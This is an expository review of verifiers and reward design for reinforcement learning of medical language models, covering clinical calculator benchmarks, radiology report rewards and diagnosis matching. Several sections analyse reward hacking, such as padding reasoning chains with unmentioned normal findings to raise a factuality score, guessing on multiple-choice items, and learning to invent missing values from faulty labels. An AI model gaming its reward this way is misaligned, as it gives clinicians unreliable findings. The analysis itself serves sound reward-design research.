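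More than half of the chains on point scores that passed the audits still had the wrong answer. The audits check the structure of the reasoning and the addition, but not whether the model read the note correctly. The faulty CURB-65 chain would pass both audits because it evaluates all five criteria and adds its two points correctly. A verifier has to compare each criterion with the chart to catch the error.

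They also tried an audit that needs no hand-written rules. It estimates how typical a chain's sequence of step names is, assuming that unusual sequences are more often wrong. This held for their own model. On equations, its most typical third of chains was right about 95 per cent of the time and its least typical third 72 per cent. With Claude Sonnet 3.5 on the point scores, typical chains were right slightly less often than unusual ones, though the difference could be chance. A model that regularly makes the same mistake will produce typical chains that are wrong.

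### Auditing the answer key

Comparing each value with a reference only helps if the reference is right. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues at Stanford (2025) checked the original MedCalc-Bench test labels in three phases, using language models for most of the work and reserving doctors' time for the disputed cases.

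In the first phase, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro examined each label with the values and logic behind it, and searched the web for the scoring rule. It did this five times for each question. The team counted a label as a likely error if at least four runs flagged it, and 279 of the 1,047 labels (26.6 per cent) met this threshold. A physician reviewed seven of the flags and agreed with all of them.

In the second phase, Gemini worked out each answer from the note and the question, without seeing the original label. It again did five runs, and a new label generally required four of them to agree. This produced 887 new labels, of which 220 differed from the original by more than 5 per cent and another 66 marked the value as impossible to compute. These two groups make up 27.3 per cent of the test set. Too few runs agreed to relabel the remaining 160 questions, which are probably harder than average,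 so the true share of bad labels may be higher.

The two phases produced similar totals by different methods, but both used the same model. If Gemini consistently misapplies a scoring rule, all five runs will contain the same error.

In the third phase, three physicians on the team worked out the answers to 50 questions, mostly without seeing either label. The new labels matched the physicians' answers on 37 questions (74 per cent) and the original labels on 10 (20 per cent). The team had picked these questions from those where the two labels disagreed most, so the original labels' 80 per cent error rate on them does not apply in general. On 601 of the 1,047 questions, the original and new labels matched to within 5 per cent.

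The agreement rule was also lenient. For whole-number scores below 20, a label counted as agreeing if it was within one point of the physician's answer. A CURB-65 score of 3 would therefore have counted as agreeing with a correct score of 2, even though a 3 moves the patient into the high-risk group. Only one physician answered each question, and physicians can miscount. The new labels are clearly better than the old ones, but they were still wrong on about a quarter of the disputed questions.

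Some of the mistakes were in the scripts, where one faulty line affects every patient it applies to. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, checked the code for all 55 calculators with the help of language models and reported more than 20 errors. The script for an index of chronic illness contained a misspelling of "liver disease", so no patient with liver disease got the points for it. Wang and colleagues found that the script for the Caprini score, which estimates the risk of blood clots, gave every woman a point that the actual rule gives only for pregnancy and certain related conditions. They also found an error in the verifier rather than the reference. The benchmark had swapped the upper and lower limits for negative answers, so no number could pass.

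CURB-65 was also on Krohn-Grimberghe's list. American laboratories report urea as urea nitrogen in mg/dL, and the limit of 7 mmol/L is 19.6 in those units. The script gave a point above 19, and Krohn-Grimberghe changed this to above 20, but neither threshold is exact. A patient with 20 mg/dL has a urea of 7.1 mmol/L and should get the point, but would not get it under the correction. The woman's urea of 9 mmol/L is about 25 mg/dL, so she gets the point with either threshold.

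### Questions that have no answer

One note in the Stanford audit describes a 58-year-old man with dangerously acidic blood. The question asks for his anion gap, a measure that helps to explain such acidity, corrected for albumin, a protein in the blood. His sodium, chloride and bicarbonate give an uncorrected gap of 136 − 101 − 5 = 30, which is very high. Nobody recorded his albumin, and the original pipeline mistook his haemoglobin of 17.1 g/dL for it. No living person could have an albumin level that high. The correction then changed the gap from 30 to −2.75, which became the reference.

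Suppose a model in training answers this question four times. In three answers, it reports that the albumin is missing. In the fourth, it makes the same mix-up and gives −2.75. Only the fourth answer matches the reference, so GRPO makes the model more likely to invent a missing value and less likely to report that it is missing.

Ye and colleagues suggest keeping such questions and changing the reference to "not available". A program can then check the step as easily as any other, by comparing the model's "unknown" with the reference. Deleting the questions would also remove the bad reward, but the model would then never practise noticing that something is missing. If nobody had measured the woman's urea, for example, her CURB-65 score would be either 1 or 2, and a model that picked one would be guessing.

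A value may also make no sense, even when the arithmetic is right, because the calculator does not suit the patient. Another question in the audit called for the sodium correction for high blood sugar in a woman whose glucose was 33 mg/dL, which is dangerously low. The formula does give 139.4, but she had no high blood sugar to correct for.

The Stanford scheme limits the risk that a model will learn to say "unknown" whenever a question is hard. It gives credit for this answer only where the reference also says "unknown", which was the case for 5.7 per cent of the training labels, so a model that always abstained would score very badly. The model was also prompted to abstain sparingly.

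### Which rule, and on which day?

Some questions have more than one right answer because the rule has changed. To compare the strength of opioids, doctors convert each dose into an equivalent amount of morphine. Ye and colleagues give the example of methadone. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used to multiply high daily doses by 12, but now multiplies by 4.7 and warns that the conversion is unreliable at higher doses. A dose of 100 mg a day therefore converts to 1,200 mg of morphine under the old rule and 470 mg under the new one. Some US states still publish the old figures, so a model could be marked wrong for following an official source.

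As with the definition of sepsis, the question has to name which version of the score to use. Otherwise, even a correction to the answer key can be a matter of opinion. For example, one of the "errors" that Krohn-Grimberghe fixed was the use of an older version of MELD, a score for liver disease, instead of MELD 3.0.

The date of the measurement can matter just as much. Many notes cover weeks of a patient's care, and the physicians in the Stanford audit often remarked that the question did not specify a time. Krohn-Grimberghe describes a man whose creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear, was 1.0 mg/dL at an outpatient visit and 2.0 in the emergency department six days later. His estimated kidney function is about 61 mL/min with the earlier value and 30 with the later one. The benchmark's reference answer uses the later value, but a model used the earlier one because it mistook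 the outpatient visit for an admission.

### What bad labels do to scores and to training

In February 2026, Ye and colleagues tested four leading models on the 887 questions with new labels. The models scored 62.5 to 69.4 per cent against the original labels, and the same answers scored 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the new ones. Gemini produced most of the new labels, so some answers from other models may be marked correct because they repeat its errors, but the physicians' answers suggest that the old labels were the larger problem.

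If 27 per cent of the original labels are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 73 per cent against them. Krohn-Grimberghe's survey of published results includes a system trained with GRPO on the original labels that scored 73.95 per cent. The audit may overcount the errors, but the system may also have learned some of them. A rule such as "add a point for every woman" would be easy to learn.

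The Stanford team tested how the new labels affected training. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with GRPO on the same 4,593 questions, in the same order and with the same settings. The only difference was whether the reward came from the original labels or the new ones. Before training, both copies scored 28 per cent on the 50 questions that the physicians had answered. After training, the copy trained on the original labels scored 38.4 per cent and the other scored 51.9 per cent, a difference of 13.5 points.

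Those 50 questions were the ones where the labels disagreed most, so they exaggerate the effect. On all 887 questions the gap was 8.7 points, which somewhat favours the new labels because the same pipeline produced both the training and test labels. On three other medical tests the gap was about one point. The reported range for the main result, 10.6 to 16.6 points, also seems too narrow for a test of 50 patients. It appears to reflect how much the scores varied between saved versions of the model rather than how much they would vary with other patients.

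Still, the direction was the same in every comparison. Even the copy with the bad labels improved on the disputed questions. A model can apparently learn a good deal from an answer key that is wrong a quarter of the time, though less than it could from a correct one.

### Results on corrected versions

The benchmark's creators began publishing corrected versions in late 2025. The most recently used version has 1,100 questions, 20 for each calculator, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests. Scores on different versions are not comparable. When Ye and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 with code, it scored 62.6 per cent on the original and 80.5 per cent on one of the revisions, but that revision had also replaced about 70 per cent of the test questions and annotations.

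Krohn-Grimberghe found that much of the difficulty lay in remembering formulas. On a corrected version of the benchmark, GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, scored 52 per cent unaided and about 82 per cent when the prompt included the calculator's specification. Doctors look these formulas up, so there seems little reason to make a model memorise them. Krohn-Grimberghe then ran a stronger model on the remaining failures and estimated that the highest achievable score was between 95 and 97 per cent, with most of the rest due to bad references and ambiguous questions. This estimate assumes that the stronger model would also have solved everything the weaker one did.

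*Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, October 2026) reported 86.7 per cent on a later correction. GPT-5.5 wrote a program for each calculator once, and a small model then read each note and filled in the values. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had scored about the same, 86.2 per cent, in an earlier report, where it wrote its own code for each question.

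The small model got 97.5 per cent of the individual values right, but 146 of its 1,100 final answers were wrong. A calculator needs about six values on average, and one wrong value can make the result wrong. The model misread the note in 80 of the failures. In the other 66, the values were right, but the program was wrong or its answer broke one of the benchmark's conventions. One program searched drug names for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", so it mistook hydrocortisone for cortisone and gave a dose of 4.89 mg instead of 6.03 mg. The team had tested each program on only eight examples, which could miss such errors. A verifier that recomputes scores can contain the same kind of mistake.

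All these questions name the calculator to use. *MedCalc-Pro* (2026) has 2,268 cases, and in some of them the model must work out which calculators it needs or use the result of one as an input to another. This is closer to what happens on a ward, but a program can check the choice of calculators only if someone has recorded which ones were appropriate.

The misread notes are the harder problem, because reading a note can require clinical judgement. One failure that Zhong and colleagues report involved a HEART score, which estimates risk in patients with chest pain and counts high cholesterol as a risk factor. The note did not mention high cholesterol, but it listed atorvastatin, a statin that lowers cholesterol. The reference score of 5 counts the drug as proof of high cholesterol, while the model did not count it and got 4. But the patient also had diabetes, and doctors often prescribe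 statins to people with diabetes whose cholesterol is normal. The program can add up the risk factors, but it cannot determine whether this man had high cholesterol.

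## Checking findings against a radiology report

Findings on a chest radiograph are easier to check than the cholesterol of the man on atorvastatin, because a radiologist writes down what the film shows. Hospitals have released many of these reports along with the images. One public collection, MIMIC-CXR, covers 227,835 imaging studies.

A verifier can therefore compare a model's findings on the 72-year-old woman's film with her radiologist's report. It first has to convert both texts into items a program can count. It then needs a rule for findings that appear in only one of them.

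### From disease labels to graphs

Most early attempts to train report-writing models with reinforcement learning rewarded wording similar to a reference report's, according to the review *Automated Radiology Report Generation* (2024). Similar wording is a poor guide to accuracy because adding or removing "no" can reverse a sentence's meaning while barely changing its text. *Faithful AI in Medicine*, a systematic review by Xie, Schenck and colleagues (2023), cites a team that found factual errors in nearly 30 per cent of machine-written summaries of radiology reports.

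One remedy was to reward agreement about diseases. A labelling program such as CheXpert or its successor CheXbert reads a report and fills in 14 labels, including lung opacity, pneumonia and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). Running it on both the model's report and the radiologist's gives two lists to compare. Precision is the share of the model's positive labels that the radiologist's report also has. Recall is the share of the radiologist's positive labels that the model's report also has. F1 combines them:

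F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Labels discard details such as location, so an opacity in the right lower lobe gets the same label as one in the left upper lobe. Later rewards therefore compared entities, such as "opacity" and "right lower lobe", and one version also checked for contradictions between the generated report and the reference. *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards* (2022) used the tool RadGraph to turn each report into a graph of entities and their relations, and based the reward on how well the two graphs agree.

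Disease labels remain in use because they are simple. *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) still uses F1 over the 14 labels as its main reward. The team noticed that most of the text in a report is boilerplate such as "there is", which GRPO credits as much as the word "effusion". Their version of GRPO gives extra weight to the words that most influence CheXbert's labels. This directs training towards the diagnostic words, but it presumably also makes the model more likely to learn CheXbert's misreadings.

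### Mining a chain of reasoning from a report

These rewards grade a finished report. In *ChestX-Reasoner*, Fan, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained a model of that name from a general model with 7 billion parameters. It writes out its reasoning before answering questions about chest radiographs. To grade that reasoning, the team took reference chains of reasoning from radiologists' reports, which usually list the findings and then give an impression, the radiologist's conclusion.

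GPT-4o was given a question, its answer and the report. It planned what to check, looked up each item in the report and joined the results into a fluent chain. For a question about whether a film shows cardiomegaly, it wrote that the heart should take up less than half the width of the chest, that the heart looks mildly enlarged, and that the ratio is therefore probably above half. The observation of mild enlargement presumably comes from the radiologist, but GPT-4o seems to have added the inference about the ratio.

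The team discarded chains that contained any observation the report did not support, using a measure explained below. Radiologists also rated the test chains for factuality, completeness and validity on a scale from −10 to 10, with averages between 7.25 and 7.97. The team removed any chain that scored below 5 on any of the three. The resulting benchmark, RadRBench-CXR, has 59,000 training questions and 1,000 test questions with chains, and another 1.2 million training questions with only answers. The paper describes all 301,000 reasoning steps as clinically validated, but the radiologist review it reports covered only the test set.

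### Three ratios and a model judge

The measure is called RadRScore. GPT-4o extracts the observations from the model's chain, the reference chain and the original report, so that "there are no signs of pneumothorax" becomes "no pneumothorax". It then decides which observations match, and three ratios follow:

factuality = model's observations that match the report ÷ all the model's observations

completeness = reference chain's observations that match the model's ÷ all the reference chain's observations

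effectiveness = model's observations that match the reference chain ÷ all the model's observations

RadRScore is the average of the three.

Suppose the woman's report reads "Opacity in the right lower lobe. No pleural effusion or pneumothorax" (no fluid or air around the lung). The question is whether she has pneumonia, and the reference chain uses two observations, the opacity and the absence of an effusion. The model writes that she has an opacity in the right lower lobe, no effusion, a small pneumothorax and an enlarged heart. The first two findings match the report. The report contradicts the third and does not mention the fourth, so both count as wrong. Factuality is 2/4, completeness is 2/2 and effectiveness is 2/4, so the model's RadRScore is 0.67.

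The division is a fixed rule, but GPT-4o supplies every number that goes into it, so the verifier is partly a model judge. In one example from the paper, a larger model, Qwen2VL-72B, wrongly wrote that a patient's heart was normal in size. It scored 0 for factuality but 1 for completeness, although the reference chain said the heart was enlarged. Either GPT-4o matched two opposite claims or the figure contains a misprint.

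Only factuality enters the training reward. For questions with a reference chain, Fan and colleagues add three parts, each worth at most 1:

reward = correct format + correct answer + factuality

A well-formatted chain therefore scores 2 if it has the right answer and no true observations, or the wrong answer and only true observations, and GRPO treats the two as equally good. The paper illustrates its method as supervising each step separately, but its equations produce one reward for the whole response, so every token gets the same advantage, including those in the sentence about the pneumothorax.

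### Findings that the report does not mention

The enlarged heart counted as wrong because the report did not mention it, but "the heart is normal" would have counted as right. Fan and colleagues accept an observation with no match in the report if it describes something as normal or a disease as absent, because they assume that radiologists may leave out normal observations but typically do not miss abnormal ones. GPT-4o applied the same assumption when it built the reference chains, recording anything the report did not mention as normal.

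It is reasonable, up to a point, to assume that a finding is absent if the report doesn't mention it. Radiologists don't list every normal structure on a film, so a verifier that marked "no rib fracture" as wrong whenever the report didn't mention rib fractures would penalise a careful model. But the assumption works better for some findings than for others.

*VisualCheXbert* does not estimate how often films with negative labels from the reports show the finding anyway, but its counts allow a rough estimate. Of the 151 films with an enlarged heart, 101 had negative labels from the reports. The other 50 had positive labels, so at most 450 of the 500 films had negative labels, and at least 22 per cent of those (101 of 450) showed an enlarged heart. The same calculation for lung opacity gives at least 30 per cent (100 of 336). These figures overstate how much radiologists left out, because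 the labelling accounts for part of the gap. They are still too high for a verifier to treat a heart as normal just because the report doesn't mention it.

If the woman's heart really is enlarged, an answer that includes this finding gets a factuality of 2/4. An answer that makes the same other three claims but describes her heart as normal gets 3/4, so training would favour the false statement.

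A model could also raise its score without learning anything about the film. The following calculation is not in the paper, but it follows from the formula. The woman's chain has two right observations and two wrong ones, for a factuality of 2/4. Now the model adds six normal findings that the report does not mention, such as a normal trachea and no rib fracture. All six count as right, so factuality rises to 8/10, although the pneumothorax and the enlarged heart are still there. In general, adding *k* such findings to a chain with *c* right observations out of *n* gives

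factuality = (c + k) ÷ (n + k)

which approaches 1 as *k* grows.

If four chains all have the right answer, but the padded one has a factuality of 0.8 and the other three have 0.5, GRPO gives the padded chain an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. One correct CURB-65 score among four would produce the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which magnifies small differences.

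Padding would not change RadRScore in this case. Completeness stays at 2/2, and the drop in effectiveness from 2/4 to 2/10 exactly cancels the gain in factuality, so the average stays at 0.67. The padding would be visible only in the separate ratios. Fan and colleagues do not report how many observations the model made before and after training, or how many of them were normal findings, so it is unclear whether padding happened.

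The assumption may fail in one of the paper's reference chains. The correct answer lists an enlarged mediastinum (the central part of the chest), an enlarged heart, lung opacity, fluid in the lungs and a support device. The chain records the first four as absent and the device as present, but ends with the answer that lists all five. The paper does not print the radiologist's report, but GPT-4o probably recorded at least some of the four as absent because the report did not mention them. The team's filter would not catch this because it compares the chain with the report, not with the answer.

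Rewards differ in how they treat a claim about something the report does not mention. The table includes two later designs, CheXPO-v2 and OraPO, which the sections below describe.

| Reward | "The heart is enlarged" | "The heart is normal" |
|---|---|---|
| ChestX-Reasoner's factuality | Counts as wrong | Counts as right |
| Agreement on disease labels, including OraPO | Counts as a false alarm | No effect |
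| CheXPO-v2's overlap with a reference chain | Lowers the score | Lowers the score |
| Leaving unmentioned findings unscored | No effect | No effect |

Xie and colleagues distinguish between output that contradicts its source and output that the source can neither confirm nor refute. Their example of the second kind is a summary that describes fluid around the right lung when the report rules out fluid around the left. Leaving such claims unscored is the fairest way to test a model, but it is risky in training because the model could invent findings without penalty as long as the report did not mention them. A compromise would be to set the penalty for each finding according to how reliably radiologists mention it when it is present. The penalty would then be larger for claiming an unmentioned pneumothorax than for claiming an unmentioned enlarged heart in an intensive care patient.

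Another option is to cap the reward. *Beyond N-grams* (Wang, Gao and colleagues) gives a report-writing model a bonus for each important medical term it uses, and caps the total so that the model cannot increase its reward through repetition. The cap is necessary because the bonus does not depend on whether the term appears in the radiologist's report. A similar cap on the reward for normal findings that the report does not mention would limit padding in ChestX-Reasoner.

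### What the process reward added

ChestX-Reasoner had an average RadRScore of 0.531, compared with 0.349 for its starting model and 0.472 for GPT-4o. Raw scores are safer to use here than the paper's percentages, which are calculated in two different ways. The "18%" gain over the starting model is a difference in percentage points, while the "2.5%" gain from the process reward is a relative increase.

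The average hides large differences between the three ratios.

| Task | Factuality | Completeness | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether one disease is present | 0.682 | 0.240 | 0.661 |
| Choose one finding from four | 0.751 | 0.430 | 0.688 |
| Choose one set of findings from four | 0.778 | 0.520 | 0.597 |
| List all abnormal findings | 0.588 | 0.282 | 0.415 |
| Say whether a finding has changed since an earlier film | 0.706 | 0.259 | 0.698 |

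The model left out about half to three quarters of the observations in the reference chains. A reward that counts only factuality would encourage this, since it penalizes the model for getting a difficult finding wrong but not for leaving it out. But GPT-4o had similar completeness on most tasks without this training, so the reward may not be the cause. Some reference chains may also contain more observations than the question needs.

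To find out what the process reward contributed, Fan and colleagues trained a version without it. That version scored 0.512, and the full model scored 0.525. The difference is weak evidence that the process reward helped, partly because the full model also trained on more questions. The version without the process reward did reinforcement learning only on questions that had no reference chain, while the full model also used questions that had one. The extra questions may account for some of the gain.

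The measure also overlaps with the reward, because factuality makes up a third of RadRScore and GPT-4o calculates it the same way in training and testing. If nothing else had changed, a rise of 0.039 in factuality would explain the whole difference. Such a rise could come from better reading of the films, but also from padding or greater caution.

The scores are also noisy. The full model scored 0.531 in the main comparison and 0.525 in this one, and the paper does not explain the difference of 0.006, which is nearly half the size of the effect. The 95 per cent intervals for the two versions, 0.501 to 0.513 and 0.515 to 0.536, are close but do not overlap. However, the intervals look unreliable, because the one reported for another version in the same experiment does not contain that version's reported average.

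The other comparisons showed much larger differences. A version trained only with reinforcement learning on final answers scored 0.343, no better than the starting model. Most of ChestX-Reasoner's improvement seems to come from supervised fine-tuning on the mined reasoning chains and the many answers, followed by ordinary outcome rewards.

### Penalising everything that does not match

Liang, An and colleagues (2025), in *CheXPO-v2*, closed the loophole for padding by changing the denominator. A program extracts entities from the model's chain, such as diseases, body parts and devices, along with the relations between them. Most of these relations concern findings, as when a tube is "located at" the chest, though one links a finding to the disease it suggests. The reward for entities is the Jaccard index:

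entity reward = entities in both chains ÷ entities in either chain

The reward for relations has the same form. Each counts half as much as a correct final answer.

For the observations in the woman's case, this index starts at 2/4, because her chain has four observations and the reference chain consists of two of them. The six extra normal findings lower it to 2/10. However, a true finding missing from the reference chain lowers the score as much as an invented one. GPT-4o also wrote these reference chains from the question, the answer and the report, so the reward partly measures how closely a model follows GPT-4o's way of reasoning. The paper lists no relation for negation, and it is unclear whether "effusion" and "no effusion" would count as the same entity.

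In the experiments, rewarding only the answer raised accuracy from 75.2 to 80.5 per cent, but the share of all responses with both a right answer and fully correct reasoning, as judged by GPT-4o, fell from 44.0 to 41.5 per cent. With the Jaccard rewards added, accuracy was 82.8 per cent and that share was 48.7 per cent. Among right answers, 59 per cent had fully correct reasoning before reinforcement learning, 52 per cent after training on answers alone and 59 per cent with the added rewards. The Jaccard rewards seem to have prevented the decline rather than improved the reasoning behind right answers.

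Liang and colleagues also tried F1 in place of the Jaccard index, and accuracy was 2.6 points lower, at 80.2 per cent. That is odd, because the Jaccard index equals F1 ÷ (2 − F1), so the two measures always rank sets of entities in the same order. They space the scores differently, which can matter once GRPO combines them with other rewards, but some of the gap may be variation between training runs. If so, other differences of two or three points in the same experiment are hard to interpret.

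### Checking each fact against the labels

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *OraPO*, returned to the 14 disease labels but checked them one statement at a time. GPT-4.1 splits the model's report into short facts, such as "no pleural effusion". A language model then decides which labels these facts support, and a formula compares the result with the labels from the radiologist's report:

reward = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

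With β = 1, this is the F1 score. A larger β gives recall more weight relative to precision. The paper explains this choice, but its table of settings does not list the value the team used.

The team trained a small model on 1,000 studies, first with a simple accuracy reward and then with the fact-level reward, and F1 rose from 0.089 to 0.291. Training the model to prefer the radiologist's report whenever all its own attempts scored zero raised F1 further, to 0.341.

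A generated report can match the radiologist's labels and still get the findings wrong. *Supplementary Material of OraPO*, by Chen, Yu and colleagues, includes a case in which the radiologist described a large area of pneumonia in the right middle lobe, a small calcified nodule in the left upper lobe and no pleural effusions. The model reported pneumonia and nodules in both lungs, and pleural effusions that had decreased. Its pneumonia and lung lesion labels count as correct despite the wrong locations, because the labels do not record the side. The model matched all five of the radiologist's labels and wrongly added a sixth, for the effusion, so its precision is 5/6, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.91.

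Radiologists who compare reports by hand use finer categories. *RadReason* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists six types of error: a false finding, an omission, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison with an earlier film that the reference does not make, and a missing comparison. A reward based on the 14 labels mainly reflects the first two. The OraPO team plans to add location, size and change over time.

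### How the reward shapes what a model reports

On MIMIC-CXR, OraPO had a precision of 0.342 and a recall of 0.811, counted over all findings together. This means that for every 100 abnormal findings in the radiologists' reports, the model would mention 81, along with 156 that the reports do not support. The table converts the scores of two other models to counts in the same way.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Findings caught, out of 100 | False alarms |
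|---|---|---|---|---|
| OraPO | 0.342 | 0.811 | 81 | 156 |
| MambaXray-L, trained on far more data | 0.561 | 0.460 | 46 | 36 |
| A model with adjustable precision and recall, at its best F1 | 0.505 | 0.656 | 66 | 64 |

The comparison is approximate, because the teams did not necessarily treat uncertain findings in the same way.

OraPO deliberately favors high recall. It argues that a missed abnormality can delay treatment, while a false alarm usually just means that the radiologist checking the draft has to look again. This is a fair argument for a screening tool, though someone has to make 156 of those extra checks for every 100 real findings. It is less convincing when the findings are steps in a chain of reasoning, because a false effusion then becomes evidence for whatever diagnosis the model reaches next.

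Which model is better depends on β. With β = 1, MambaXray-L scores slightly higher than OraPO, 0.505 to 0.481. OraPO leads 0.64 to 0.48 with β = 2 and trails 0.39 to 0.54 with β = 0.5. The right β depends on how much harm a missed finding does compared with a false alarm, which can't be determined from a radiology report. A fixed reward formula therefore includes a judgement about these harms, even if nobody discussed it.

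The third model in the table makes this choice visible. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation*, at Ohio State University, give part of the reward according to a setting λ between 0 and 1:

clinical reward = λ × precision + (1 − λ) × recall

They pick λ at random for each training example and tell the model its value, so one model learns to write reports for the whole range of values. A user can choose a value for each film. On the same images, raising λ from 0 to 1 increases precision and lowers recall, and F1 is highest at 0.3. A hospital could use a low value to screen healthy people and a high one to confirm a suspected disease.

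In CheXPO-v2, the effect was in the same direction but smaller. Rewarding precision gave a precision of 0.540 and a recall of 0.399, and rewarding recall gave 0.507 and 0.417. The Jaccard reward gave the highest recall, 0.421, so rewarding recall directly does not always produce the highest recall.

### When the report is a poor reference

All these scores treat the radiologist's report as correct. But in *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports*, reviewers of the images disagreed with the labels from 433 of the 1,000 reports. Some of these disagreements may come from the labelling rather than from the radiologists, but a verifier that uses such labels is affected by both kinds of error.

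A majority vote among several radiologists makes a more accurate record than one radiologist's reading. If three radiologists were each right 90 per cent of the time and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 97 per cent of the time. Radiologists probably make some of the same mistakes on difficult films, so the gain would be smaller.

OraPO tested its model on 200 films that three radiologists had labelled in this way. Recall averaged 0.641 over the 14 labels, compared with 0.832 on a test set with labels from reports. The films were different, so the drop does not measure errors in the reports. But MambaXray-L's recall hardly changed between the two sets, from 0.319 to 0.326. This suggests that OraPO's very high recall may depend partly on the kind of labels it was trained to match, though with 200 patients and several rare conditions, chance could also have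 contributed.

Reports can also describe things that aren't visible on the film. Radiologists often compare a film with an earlier one, and the Ohio State team acknowledges that some of its training reports mention a previous examination, although the model received only the current image. A model rewarded for matching such a report has to guess what changed. Training of this kind may explain why the generated report in OraPO's example says that effusions had "decreased", since the radiologist's report does not mention an earlier film.

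Other findings appear in the report but do not affect the reward. In one of the Ohio State team's examples, the report mentions a curved spine and an old deformity of the left collarbone, and the model left out both. None of the 14 labels covers a curved spine, so omitting it did not lower the model's reward.

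## Checking a diagnosis against a known answer

A diagnosis is often a single name, so it should be easier to compare with a reference than a radiologist's report, which can contain a dozen findings. The difficulty of the comparison depends largely on the form of the answer. A model can pick a multiple-choice option, name a disease or write a ranked list of possible diagnoses, and each form needs a different verifier.

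### Matching a letter

Multiple-choice exam questions have the simplest verifier, a program that compares one letter with the answer key. *MED-RLVR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used this check to train a small base model (3 billion parameters) on 10,178 questions from MedQA, a collection of US licensing-exam questions. The training data contained no examples of reasoning. An answer scored 1 for the right letter, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for breaking the required format.

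The model did about as well on MedQA's test questions as a copy trained on the same answer key by supervised fine-tuning. It scored about 8 percentage points higher than the copy on health questions from a different test, MMLU-Pro. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward, because the fine-tuned copy answered without writing any reasoning first.

*Beyond Distillation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to larger models, using GRPO and 19,178 questions. Its 8-billion-parameter model, AlphaMed, improved from 58.7 to 76.2 per cent on MedQA and from 13.0 to 22.1 per cent on MedXpertQA, a much harder test. A 70-billion-parameter version reached 87.5 per cent on MedQA and 32.6 per cent on MedXpertQA.

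One experiment by Liu and colleagues makes these gains harder to interpret. They sorted the questions by how often the untrained model answered them correctly in five attempts. A model trained only on the questions it had already got right all five times beat HuatuoGPT-o1, an earlier medical model, on MedXpertQA. It presumably had little medicine left to learn from those questions, so it may have learned useful habits, such as working through the options before choosing one. Liu and colleagues warn that high scores on current tests may not reflect genuine reasoning.

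Guessing is a problem in training as well as in testing. During training, AlphaMed generated eight answers to each question. With four options, eight blind guesses have a 90 per cent chance (1 − 0.75⁸) of including at least one correct answer. GRPO then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the correct guess.

Multiple-choice options also narrow the possible answers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues suspect that this is why their model began to state its answer before reasoning, a shortcut that checking only the answer letter could not reveal.

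Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025), in *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, tested whether models trained to choose the correct option letter can also write correct answers when no options are given. A 7-billion-parameter AlphaMed model scored 40.5 per cent on exam questions with options and 9.5 per cent on versions without them. Prompting it to reason step by step raised the score without options to 24.5 per cent. The team also trained its own model on the same questions, with fewer training steps and an added reward for format. That model scored 39.3 per cent with options and 46.3 per cent without. It had scored 43.2 per cent without options before training, so the letter reward added about three points.

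### From exam questions to written answers

In December 2024, *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs* described a way to turn multiple-choice exam questions into open-ended ones while keeping the answer key. The team started with 192,000 questions and removed those that all three small models answered correctly, along with short questions, questions that asked for the incorrect option and questions with several correct answers. GPT-4o then removed any question whose answer might be ambiguous or not unique, and rewrote the rest without options. This left about 40,000 "verifiable problems".

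The team therefore made its questions verifiable partly by choosing which ones to keep. Some of the filters removed questions for which a doctor might defend a second answer, and such questions are probably more common on a ward than in an exam. Success on the remaining 40,000 questions is weak evidence of success on the removed ones.

GPT-4o also served as the verifier, comparing the model's final answer with the reference and returning true or false. The reward was 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a wrong one, and 0 for an answer given without reasoning first. The team checked 200 of the verifier's gradings by hand, apparently 200 for each of the two training stages, since the percentages end in .5.

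| Verifier | Correct gradings, first stage | Correct gradings, second stage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.5% | 94.5% |
| Searching the response for the reference text | 70.5% | 74.5% |

With 200 gradings, a measured accuracy of 94.5 per cent is compatible with a true accuracy of about 90 to 97 per cent. The paper reports only the overall accuracy, so it is unclear how many errors were false acceptances and how many were false rejections. Reinforcement learning with this verifier raised the 8-billion-parameter model's MedQA score from 69.0 to 72.6 per cent.

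### One disease, several names

Text matching is unreliable because a disease or treatment can have several names. Qiu, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *Training Medical QA Models Based on Mixed Rewards*, scored written answers with the Jaccard index, the number of words an answer shares with the reference divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. "Administer intravenous normal saline" scored 0 against the reference "IV NS", which means the same thing. "Penicillamine" also scored 0 because the answer key misspelled the drug as "Pencillamine". "Peutz-Jeghers syndrome" scored 0.33 because the key left out an "s". By the same formula, "viral pneumonia" would score 0.33 against "bacterial pneumonia", so a correct diagnosis and an incorrect one can earn the same reward.

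*Med-U1* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had a similar problem with BLEU, another measure of shared wording. In one case, the reference was a full sentence stating that a fetus at term weighs about six times as much as the placenta, a ratio of 6:1. The model answered "6:01" and scored 0.01. The team switched to an average of two other text scores and passed any answer above a threshold. This method penalizes short answers less but still measures wording.

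Subtypes are harder to check than synonyms. Suppose the reference for the 72-year-old woman is "pneumococcal pneumonia", which names the bacterium, and the model writes "pneumonia". The answer is right but incomplete. If the reference is "pneumonia" and the model writes "pneumococcal pneumonia", the model has added a claim that can't be checked against the reference. "Lung disease" is also true of her, but it would be equally true if she had a collapsed lobe or cancer, so it is too broad to be useful. A verifier that can only return true or false has to mark each of these answers as one or the other.

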